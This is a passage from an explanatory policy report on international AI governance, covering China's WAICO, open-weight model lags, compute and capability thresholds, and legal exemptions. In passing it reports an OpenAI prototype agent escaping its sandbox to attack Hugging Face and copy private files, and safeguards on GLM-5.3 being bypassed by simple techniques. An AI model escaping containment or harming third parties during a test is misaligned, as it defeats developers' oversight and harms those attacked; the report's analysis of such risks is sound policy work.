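Most of the 38 signatories, which Xinhua calls "founding members", are not yet parties to the agreement. At least two have completed their domestic approval. China was the first, when the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November and told its Foreign Ministry to notify Beijing, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reports. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification.

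The date the agreement takes effect is less clear. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives it as 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may be describing only Russia's acceptance. On 10 November China was still preparing for WAICO to become fully operational.

A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit as observers any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, so the United States could attend without joining. Neither SESEC nor Xinhua explains how the Council votes or who pays for the organisation. A year before the signing, an opinion piece on the Chinese state broadcaster's site (CGTN, 2025) promised votes for companies and a tiered path to membership, but SESEC's account of the signed agreement includes neither.

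The voting rule could decide whether WAICO ever constrains a frontier developer. If the Council needs consensus, China, like every other member, can block any rule that would slow its own companies. If the Council needs only a simple majority, 20 members could outvote China, but they would still have to persuade it to comply. Funding also matters, because a Secretariat that relied on China for most of its budget would hesitate to criticise a Chinese laboratory.

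The agreement aims for WAICO to help ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. The list does not include testing models or collecting accident reports. A summary that Kazakhstan's government published before the signing, reported by Zakon.kz, also mentions shared approaches to safe development, but "exclusively" for civilian purposes. On that basis, WAICO would exclude military AI, as the UN's panel and dialogue do.

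### A map of fifteen AI institutions

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues tried to work out what WAICO would add to existing bodies. They compared its proposed design with 14 other instruments and institutions, including the EU AI Act, the G7's code of conduct and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. They recorded whether each one selects members by shared values, capability or region, runs as a club, or is open to all, and scored its breadth of membership from 0 (a narrow club) to 1 (universal).

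They also read each founding text for its emphasis on certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of these scores into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that stressed only rights and safety would score −2, and one that stressed only the other three would score +3. The EU AI Act scores −2, the Council of Europe convention −1.5, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and WAICO +2. A statement by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, Brazil and India, also scores +2, but the group is a club with a breadth of only 0.4. Guey and colleagues place only WAICO and the 2023 initiative in the region that combines universal membership with an orientation toward sovereignty and development. Because the 2023 initiative was only a declaration, they conclude that WAICO would fill a position no existing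 organisation holds.

That position is real but less empty than it sounds. UNESCO's recommendation is just as open and scores +1, half a point below the 2023 initiative. Half a point is the smallest step in the scoring, so a different judgment about a single principle would put the two level. Guey and colleagues consider the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with near-universal membership that works on the digital divide, but set it aside as a technical agency rather than a general body for governing AI. They admit that their point is narrow.

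The index also tests China's central claim poorly, because it subtracts safety scores from development scores. A body that took both seriously would score closer to the middle than one that ignored safety. WAICO's +2 could come from full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety and none for rights, or from lower marks for the first three and none for safety.

Guey and colleagues scored WAICO from a founding proposal, which is easier to make broad and generous than a negotiated legal text, and compared it with bodies already in operation. They chose the other cases from more than a hundred, partly for their prominence. They had not tested whether independent coders would agree with their scores. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth works in Brazil, another WAICO signatory. They declare no competing interests and published their data so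 that others could redo the scoring.

They also predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries, that it would set no political condition for entry, and that few of its members would belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a mainly Western group that asks for shared democratic values. The signatories and the open membership rule bear out the first two predictions. The third has also held up, since only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, of the 37 states on SESEC's list, are in the Global Partnership. These results make the description of WAICO's place more credible, but they can't show whether anyone will be safer.

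### Thin duties and Chinese influence

Critics can fairly say that WAICO asks little of its members on safety. Its defenders can answer that organisations often start with easy subjects and add harder ones once members trust each other. Technical standards can also change behaviour without legal force, since a company that wants to sell in 38 countries has good reason to follow their standards. The Business Times argues that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. But WAICO's listed functions sound more like work on data exchange between systems, and standards for that do nothing to keep an AI agent inside its sandbox.

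Chinese dominance is a more serious worry. China proposed WAICO, hosts it, keeps the official treaty documents and has much stronger AI companies than any other member. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether members will have a real say or just adopt Chinese-led standards. CGTN reports that the US State Department has warned of the export of "techno-authoritarian governance", and replies that WAICO sets no ideological conditions. That reply doesn't address the worry about dominance, because a body can admit every state and still do what its richest member wants.

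A better defence is that members have other options. Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, and Russia has its own reasons for being in WAICO. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that he expected WAICO to help sell Russian AI abroad. Guey and colleagues think WAICO most resembles a caucus, in which developing countries could agree on a common position and take it to larger forums. That would suit Brazil or Indonesia, which can bargain with several suppliers, but Lesotho would find it harder to refuse a standard that came with free training and cheap models.

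WAICO's relation to the UN is ambiguous. Chinese officials say it will support the UN's work, and Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Developing countries have few AI diplomats, and a third set of meetings could draw those diplomats away from the UN's panel and dialogue.

Many safety advocates' main objection is that Beijing resists any slowdown that would keep it behind. At the July conference, Xi warned against applying national security too broadly to AI and criticised restrictions on the export of advanced chips, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. An organisation that exists to spread AI seems poorly suited to negotiating a limit on it.

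The two aims are more compatible than this suggests. Kenya can train nurses to use today's models while Moonshot and OpenAI refrain from building much stronger ones. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI. Most WAICO members have no frontier developer to restrain, so a limit would have little direct effect on them. The obstacle is that China would give up its chance to catch up with the United States.

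### China's rules at home

China's rules for its own companies are stricter than any that WAICO imposes. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Unlike the White House's vetting framework, these requirements are compulsory, and the Chinese government can keep a product off the market.

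The assessment mostly covers what a chatbot writes. A technical standard that Chinese regulators issued in 2024 lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, starting with breaches of "core socialist values", then discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. China therefore applies a political test to chatbots at home that it does not apply to states joining WAICO. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a Chinese laboratory running an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face would not need an assessment under them.

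Chinese developers have told the public less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American ones. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Zhipu, the two Chinese companies in its *AI Safety Index*, while the best American company, Anthropic, got only a C+. The institute cautioned that its index rewards self-governance and public disclosure, which are less customary in China, where companies answer more to regulators. That is a reasonable excuse for telling Chinese citizens less, because their government can see the assessments, but it doesn't help foreign users, such as a hospital in Nairobi that runs a Chinese model. Beijing could fairly easily give WAICO some role in safety by sharing those assessments with the other members and requiring Chinese developers to warn them when a test finds a problem.

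## How many states and developers must be covered

Most WAICO members have no frontier developer, so whether their membership matters for safety depends on who could cause a disaster. If any careless developer could, an agreement has to reach almost all of them, but if only the leading developers could, a handful of parties would be enough. Supporters of the five positions disagree about this, often without saying so. Those who want Washington and Beijing to agree first mostly worry about dangers that only the most capable models pose, while those who want universal membership tend to think of harm that dozens of developers, or a criminal with a downloaded model, could do. Amodei's plan and the Trump administration's hope of staying ahead both depend on how quickly others catch up.

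### Dangers from the leaders and dangers from anyone

Some dangers come only from a model that is better than everyone else's. Scher and colleagues mention AI that undermines nuclear deterrence and so tempts a government to strike first. A state would need a large advantage over its rival to try this, so an agreement among the few states that could gain such an advantage would address most of the danger. It would also help when the two leaders in a race skip safety tests because each fears the other.

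Other dangers require only a fixed level of ability. A model that can help a criminal design a pathogen can still do so after better models appear, and every developer that reaches that level is another possible source of harm. For cyberattacks, the level needed to do real damage probably rises over time, because defences improve too. The risk of losing control of an AI system begins with the leading companies and later spreads to others. The first system able to escape its developer permanently will probably come from a leading company, but less careful companies will later be able to build equally capable ones.

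If ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a certain kind of accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is about 18 per cent. An agreement that cuts the risk to 0.2 per cent each for nine of them lowers the total to just under 4 per cent, a big improvement even with one developer left out. But if that developer is careless and has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the agreement lowers the total only from 25 per cent to 12 per cent.

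An agreement must cover nearly all states and developers when a single failure would be irreversible, as Scher and colleagues believe of superintelligence. A lone outsider with a 2 per cent risk of causing such a failure each year has a 45 per cent chance of causing one within 30 years. Less coverage can be enough for cyberattacks, because countries can recover from most of them and benefit from any reduction in their number.

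### Who is near the frontier

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Five American frontier developers signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon now has the best American open-weight model, Ergo. At least four Chinese developers are not far behind: Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai), Alibaba and DeepSeek. The strongest candidate outside the two countries is Mistral, in France. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* includes it among six companies with open-weight models that can compete with the frontier, but Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* judged in December 2025 that neither Mistral nor the American companies had an open model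 as good as the top Chinese ones. An agreement between the United States and China would cover ten of these 11 developers.

Computing power looks even more concentrated, although the figures are poor. Anthropic cites an 11-to-1 US advantage over China, which would give the United States about 92 per cent of the two countries' combined total. But this is a forecast that assumes tighter export controls, which Anthropic favours. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, so counting chips by location gives a different total from counting them by user. The estimate leaves out third countries, whose share is the figure that designers of a two-state agreement would most need.

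A shortage of American chips does not necessarily keep a developer from competing either. According to AI Central, Zhipu trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, entirely on Huawei chips.

### How far behind the followers are

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates also roughly indicate China's position.

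*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method, which is to take each open model's score on a general index and find the first day a public closed model had matched it. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

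Epoch AI uses a more elaborate index, based on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised to compare models that had not taken the same tests. They gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each test *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and then looked for the values that best fitted 1,324 real scores:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, equivalent to a little over four months of progress.

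Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch's index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* and found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the index that Epoch AI built from about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can construct a working attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the British AI Security Institute's own tests, in which the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

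| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model on one day | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
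| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Open models may be weaker at cybersecurity than at other tasks. They also do better on public tests than on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Timing also contributes, since Barry's estimate came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

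All these methods measure the lead from the date a closed model becomes public, and Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The American lead is therefore probably longer than the table shows. The cybersecurity and private-test figures seem a better guide to dangerous abilities, because a model can score well on familiar questions without being able to help someone break into a network.

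### Why more developers become capable

Each year developers need less training compute to reach the same ability, because they find better methods and better data. Ho and colleagues estimate that this algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the result of a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years and less than $5 million in three, even if chips got no cheaper. Far more companies, and more governments, could then afford such a run.

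Consider a developer with one-hundredth of the leader's compute. It reaches the leader's present level once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, which takes *t* years, where 6ᵗ = 100:

t = ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 4.61 / 1.79 ≈ 2.6 years

By the time a smaller developer matches today's best models, the leader will have built better ones, so the smaller developer may be no closer to the leader. But if today's best models are already good enough to do serious harm, one more developer will be able to use such a model to cause it.

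The calculation assumes that new methods spread to everyone at once and work as well for small training runs as for large ones. If leaders manage to keep each method secret for a year, the smaller developer needs a year longer. A slower rate of improvement also lengthens the wait, by more the less compute the developer has:

| Share of the leader's compute | Sixfold a year | Sixfold, with methods a year late | Threefold a year |
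|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |
| One-hundredth | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| One-thousandth | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 6.3 years |

Some advantages may never spread. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their own users, which a rival can't copy from a research paper. On the other hand, the table holds the smaller developer's compute fixed. If that developer doubled its compute every year, starting with one-hundredth of the compute would be enough after 1.9 years instead of 2.6.

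China's record suggests that the calculation can overestimate how long catching up takes. It implies that a developer with one-eleventh of the leader's compute would need about 16 months, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The comparison is very rough, because the one-eleventh figure is a forecast for a whole country, not the size of any company's training run. Still, a developer can catch up without much compute by copying.

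### Copying through open weights and distillation

The quickest way to get a strong model is to download one. A company in a country with no frontier developer can download Kimi K3.1 Pro today, which is about three months behind the public frontier. Building an equally capable model might take it years. The company can also modify the downloaded model, including its safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights takes later users out of an agreement's reach. While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can refuse customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, and a party to the agreement can require it to do all three. Once the developer publishes the weights, users need no account and have no continuing contact with it. Only their own governments can regulate them, and those governments may not be parties to the agreement or may not know the users exist.

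Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how quickly this can happen with a dangerous ability. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Trusted defenders given access to it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Zhipu's open model also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but The Decoder reports that the British institute also found open models' safeguards easy to bypass.

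*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. An agreement that delayed the release of such models would give defenders more time, but after a release, the agreement could do little about users in countries that hadn't joined.

Open weights also help defenders. According to the Japanese site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, when Hugging Face came under attack, closed frontier models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so it defended itself with a GLM model from Zhipu. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it.

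The largest open models are also hard to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips. Most people who use such a model have to rent it from a hosting company, which a government can regulate. This obstacle may not last, because models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

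A developer can distill a stronger model without having its weights, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This gives the developer some of the results of the other company's spending without having to discover that company's methods. Any company that sells access to a model exposes it to distillation. The company can ban suspicious customers, but they can open new accounts. @IT reports that developers complain of broken terms of service rather than infringed copyright because the law on copyright in models is unclear.

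Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has narrowed the American lead. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 partly from Claude, but that this explains only some of the model's ability, since it is also much larger than earlier open models. He adds that Kimi K3 probably does better on tests than in practical use. If so, distillation narrows the measured lead more than the real one. Distillation also depends on the leader continuing to sell access to better models, which matters for what would happen in a pause.

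### Would a pause buy six months, or a few years?

Later evidence fits quite well with Scher and colleagues' estimate that an American pause alone would gain around six months. Epoch AI puts the average lag for Chinese models at seven months, Mowshowitz's best guess for Kimi K3 was six, and Zhipu took about five months to follow Mythos Preview. In May, Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The main evidence for a shorter gap is Raschka's estimate of three months, but it leaves out unreleased American models.

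But a pause by American companies alone could delay the danger by longer than their lead over China. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous level of ability in two years, and Chinese companies are six months behind. If the Americans stop and the Chinese continue at the same pace, the Chinese get there in two and a half years, a delay of six months. If Chinese progress slows by a quarter, because there are no new American models to distil and fewer American methods to borrow, they need three years and four months, a delay of 16 months. Six months is a reasonable estimate of the lead, but it may therefore underestimate the delay.

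The evidence is much weaker for their other estimate, of a couple of years if China paused too. It matches the 2.6 years in the calculation above only if the best developer in a third country has about one-hundredth of the leaders' compute. A developer with one-tenth would need 1.3 years.

A third country could also save time by starting from an existing open model. A French company, for example, could build on Kimi K3.1 Pro now. It would still need chips and skilled researchers to get past the current frontier, which no company outside the United States and China has yet reached.

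The agreement itself could lengthen the wait. The two leaders make many of the discoveries that the calculation assumes everyone will share. If they stopped publishing research and weights, and efficiency elsewhere rose only 2.4-fold a year (half as fast on a logarithmic scale), a developer with one-hundredth of their compute would need about five years. They could also refuse to sell that developer chips. Reaching today's frontier would therefore plausibly take a couple of years, but the evidence is consistent with anything from one to five. Reaching superintelligence would take longer, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much longer.

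## Which AI systems and companies an agreement reaches

Those estimates assume that an agreement covers every dangerous training run in its member states. Its rules therefore have to identify dangerous models in advance, but nobody knows how to define such models directly. Drafters instead choose a trigger that is easier to check, such as the compute a developer used, its revenue or its model's test results.

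### Compute, revenue and capability

Compute is the most common trigger, but drafters disagree widely about the threshold. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and imposes its heavier duties only on companies that also meet a revenue test.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²² operations | Get approval and accept monitoring |
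| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | Not train the model at all |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use |

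*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator, and tests would then determine which safeguards the model needs. EU law works roughly like this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is less capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

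California's officials have no such power over individual models, and they may already need it. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the San Francisco company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. California's definition of a frontier model therefore seems to miss some of the most capable models in the world.

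The EU's lower threshold would still cover a model trained with, say, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but perhaps not an equally capable model trained later. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably tell whether a model exceeds a threshold unless its developer tells them.

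Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year, because many developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Kaplan's statement suggests that the second range may be too high. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would be risky while models below it are becoming more capable.

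Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that rises with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, it would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would suit dangers that come only from the leading models, but it would be a mistake for dangers that arise at a fixed level of ability, because a developer could release a model as dangerous as last year's best without coming under the rules.

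Some developers will also try to stay under a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, took up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now get much of their progress from later training, synthetic data and distillation, which regulators often don't count. A company could train a huge model for its own use, distil it into a small one and sell only the small one. Unless the rule also counts the large model's compute, the small model can stay below the threshold while keeping much of the large model's ability.

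A revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork they can't afford, but it is a poor guide to danger. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million), less than a tenth of California's threshold. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A large company might also move its laboratory into a separate firm to stay under the threshold, which is why California counts the revenue of affiliates.

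Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest looking at a company's spending on AI research instead. Kaplan's statement strengthens their case because he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that trains each model cheaply may still spend enormous sums on the experiments behind it.

Capability thresholds are based most directly on what makes a system dangerous. If an agreement had set one for breaking into computer networks, it could have covered the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face, regardless of its compute or whether OpenAI meant to sell it. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and whether the model crosses the threshold depends a lot on who interprets the results.

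Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In early November 2026 METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. A few days later Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of anything it had observed in current ones.

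In this case, a company and an evaluator it had invited in disagreed about the company's own threshold. The United States and China would disagree much more easily. An agreement would probably work best if it combined a low compute threshold, to identify models for officials to examine, with agreed tests to determine what happens next. The low threshold would catch many harmless models, but notifying an official about one takes little effort.

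### Armies, laboratories and published weights

Most rules leave out whole areas of activity, however capable the model. The EU AI Act, as reproduced by ETO, an American research group, exempts AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would still apply to a system that OpenAI sold to both banks and armies, but not to a version built only for the Pentagon. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which is not exempt. Police who use AI to look for a terrorist could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

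Governments want this military exemption because they don't want foreigners inspecting their weapons, and without it an agreement might not attract any great power. But the exemption also lets a state move its most dangerous work from a company to its armed forces without breaking the agreement. The UN's two AI bodies and, apparently, WAICO have the same gap.

Research before release is another common exemption. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that the AI Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market. This spares scientists from seeking approval for every experiment, and it made sense when an unreleased model could do little harm. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI could argue that its July test was a laboratory test and that it never meant its agents to reach the real world.

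Developers use some finished models internally but never sell them. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report mentions a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company would use only internally. Copies of such a model can write a company's code and help design the model's successor. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the evaluation group Apollo Research, sets out four readings of the Act that would bring internal use under it. It also examines the objections, especially the complicated exemption for scientific research.

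The Commission's guidance partly supports him. It treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for serving customers or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An internal model that helps serve a bank's customers would count. A model that only helps Anthropic build a better one might not, although it worries safety researchers far more. California addresses internal use more directly, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed. But this requirement applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it may miss models trained more efficiently.

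EU law exempts developers of open-weight models from some paperwork if their licences are truly free. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, whose developers must test them and reduce their risks just as developers of closed models must. The law is weaker after a model is published, because someone who modifies it becomes responsible as its provider only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. Removing the safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that, so someone can do it and pass on the result without taking on the original developer's duties. The Commission had a good reason to set the threshold high, since a hospital that adapts a model to its own records should not have to assess whether the model could help make a bioweapon. A better rule might consider what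 the modification does instead of how much compute it uses.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention contains several of these exemptions and limits how states can join. Its drafters wanted a "globally applicable" legal framework, but as of late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only the EU's ratification. If enough other signatories ratified this month, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

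China cannot join before the convention enters into force. The convention is open for signature only to the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the non-members that helped draft it. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) lists 11 of these non-members and describes them as sharing its values and aims. Five have signed, including the United States and Japan, while Australia and Mexico are among those that have not. Any other state needs an invitation from the Council's Committee of Ministers, which can issue one only once the convention is in force.

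The convention gives parties considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. A party that chooses "other appropriate measures" over the convention's own principles does not have to pass a law, because the explanatory report allows administrative and even voluntary measures. The United States could ratify and offer the voluntary White House accord as its measure. A party can also change its choice at any time. Norway, which has signed but not ratified, has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, but it could switch to weaker measures once it becomes a party. Each party names its own oversight body and reports to the others within two years of joining. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they are supposed to negotiate.

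The Council of Europe's research exemption is narrower than the EU's, since it ends where testing could interfere with human rights. Copying private files from Hugging Face plausibly did interfere with them. But OpenAI thought its sandbox was sealed, and a company that believes its test can't hurt anyone has no reason to apply the rules beforehand.

Under the convention, parties should also exchange information about serious risks that arise in research, which would be useful after an accident. But this applies only "as appropriate" and only to effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so an American government could easily withhold such information if it wanted to.

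If the convention took effect between the EU and a few small European states, it would cover the home state of only one of the 11 developers at or near the frontier, Mistral. If the United States also ratified, the number would rise to seven. But the United States could probably ratify without requiring any of its six developers to do anything new, so the increase would not mean much.

### The home state and the market

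An agreement usually reaches a company through the government of its home state, which can search its offices, question its staff and shut down its computers. Zhipu's home state is China, so an agreement can reach it this way only if China accepts the rules. Companies sometimes move to escape a government. Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Moving would be harder for a frontier developer, which depends on huge data centres and on engineers who may not want to leave.

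Other governments can set conditions for selling in their markets. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (INNOQ, *Article 2*). The European Commission counts offering downloads, as well as paid services, as placing a model on the market. If Europeans can download a Zhipu model that poses systemic risk, Zhipu has to appoint a representative in the EU and meet the same duties as OpenAI.

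Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. €15 million is more than a third of Zhipu's 2024 revenue. The EU's AI Office can now also carry out inspections and impose daily penalties over certain AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

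Collecting the money from a company with no European office would be much harder. A developer can also give up the market. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its Hunyuan open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European business that built a model with such an exclusion into its product would take on the developer's duties. This gives European customers some protection, but a criminal in Europe can still download the files, and European law gives Tencent no reason to make them safer.

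The market route therefore works best on companies that need European customers, and at the frontier those companies are mostly American. A Chinese developer that gives its model away loses much less by staying out of the European market. If an agreement relied on this route alone, it would restrain American developers more than Chinese ones, which is what the Trump administration fears from global rules.

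In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back, according to TechCentral. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board. The body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country.

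Hassabis does not explain how the body would make Chinese developers take part. It could test an open-weight model without their help by downloading it, but only after release, when the 30 days would be of no use. If the model failed, the US government could forbid American cloud companies to host it. The developer would lose some users and prestige, but the ban would not affect copies elsewhere. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access rather than barriers, so he might not consider the lack of American approval much of a loss. Hassabis would also exempt start-ups. Moonshot was founded only in 2023, and a rule that exempted it for being new would leave out one of the developers he most needs to include.

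*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using market access to put pressure on AI companies' home states. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country's laws on civilian AI met agreed standards and whether its regulators enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods that contained AI from an uncertified country or were made using such AI anywhere in the supply chain. They could also refuse to sell that country AI chips. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits governments' safety oversight and each government supervises its own airlines.

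Under this plan, China would have to supervise Moonshot and Zhipu properly or risk losing trade in many other products. This is a cleverer way to reach an open-weight developer than banning its model, because the people who would lose money have influence in Beijing. But the threat might be too powerful to use, since the EU imports more than €500 billion of goods from China a year. Customs officers also have no way of knowing whether the engineers behind a car or a phone used Moonshot's model, Kimi. Members could plausibly threaten a small country with few exports, but the threat would be hard to believe against China, so the plan probably needs China to agree to it at the start.

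### What companies have signed themselves

A company can also accept international rules without waiting for any government. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring and limiting severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in extreme cases, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. Because this promise applies to development as well as release, it covers more of a company's work before release than the AI Act does.

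| | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | EU code of practice |
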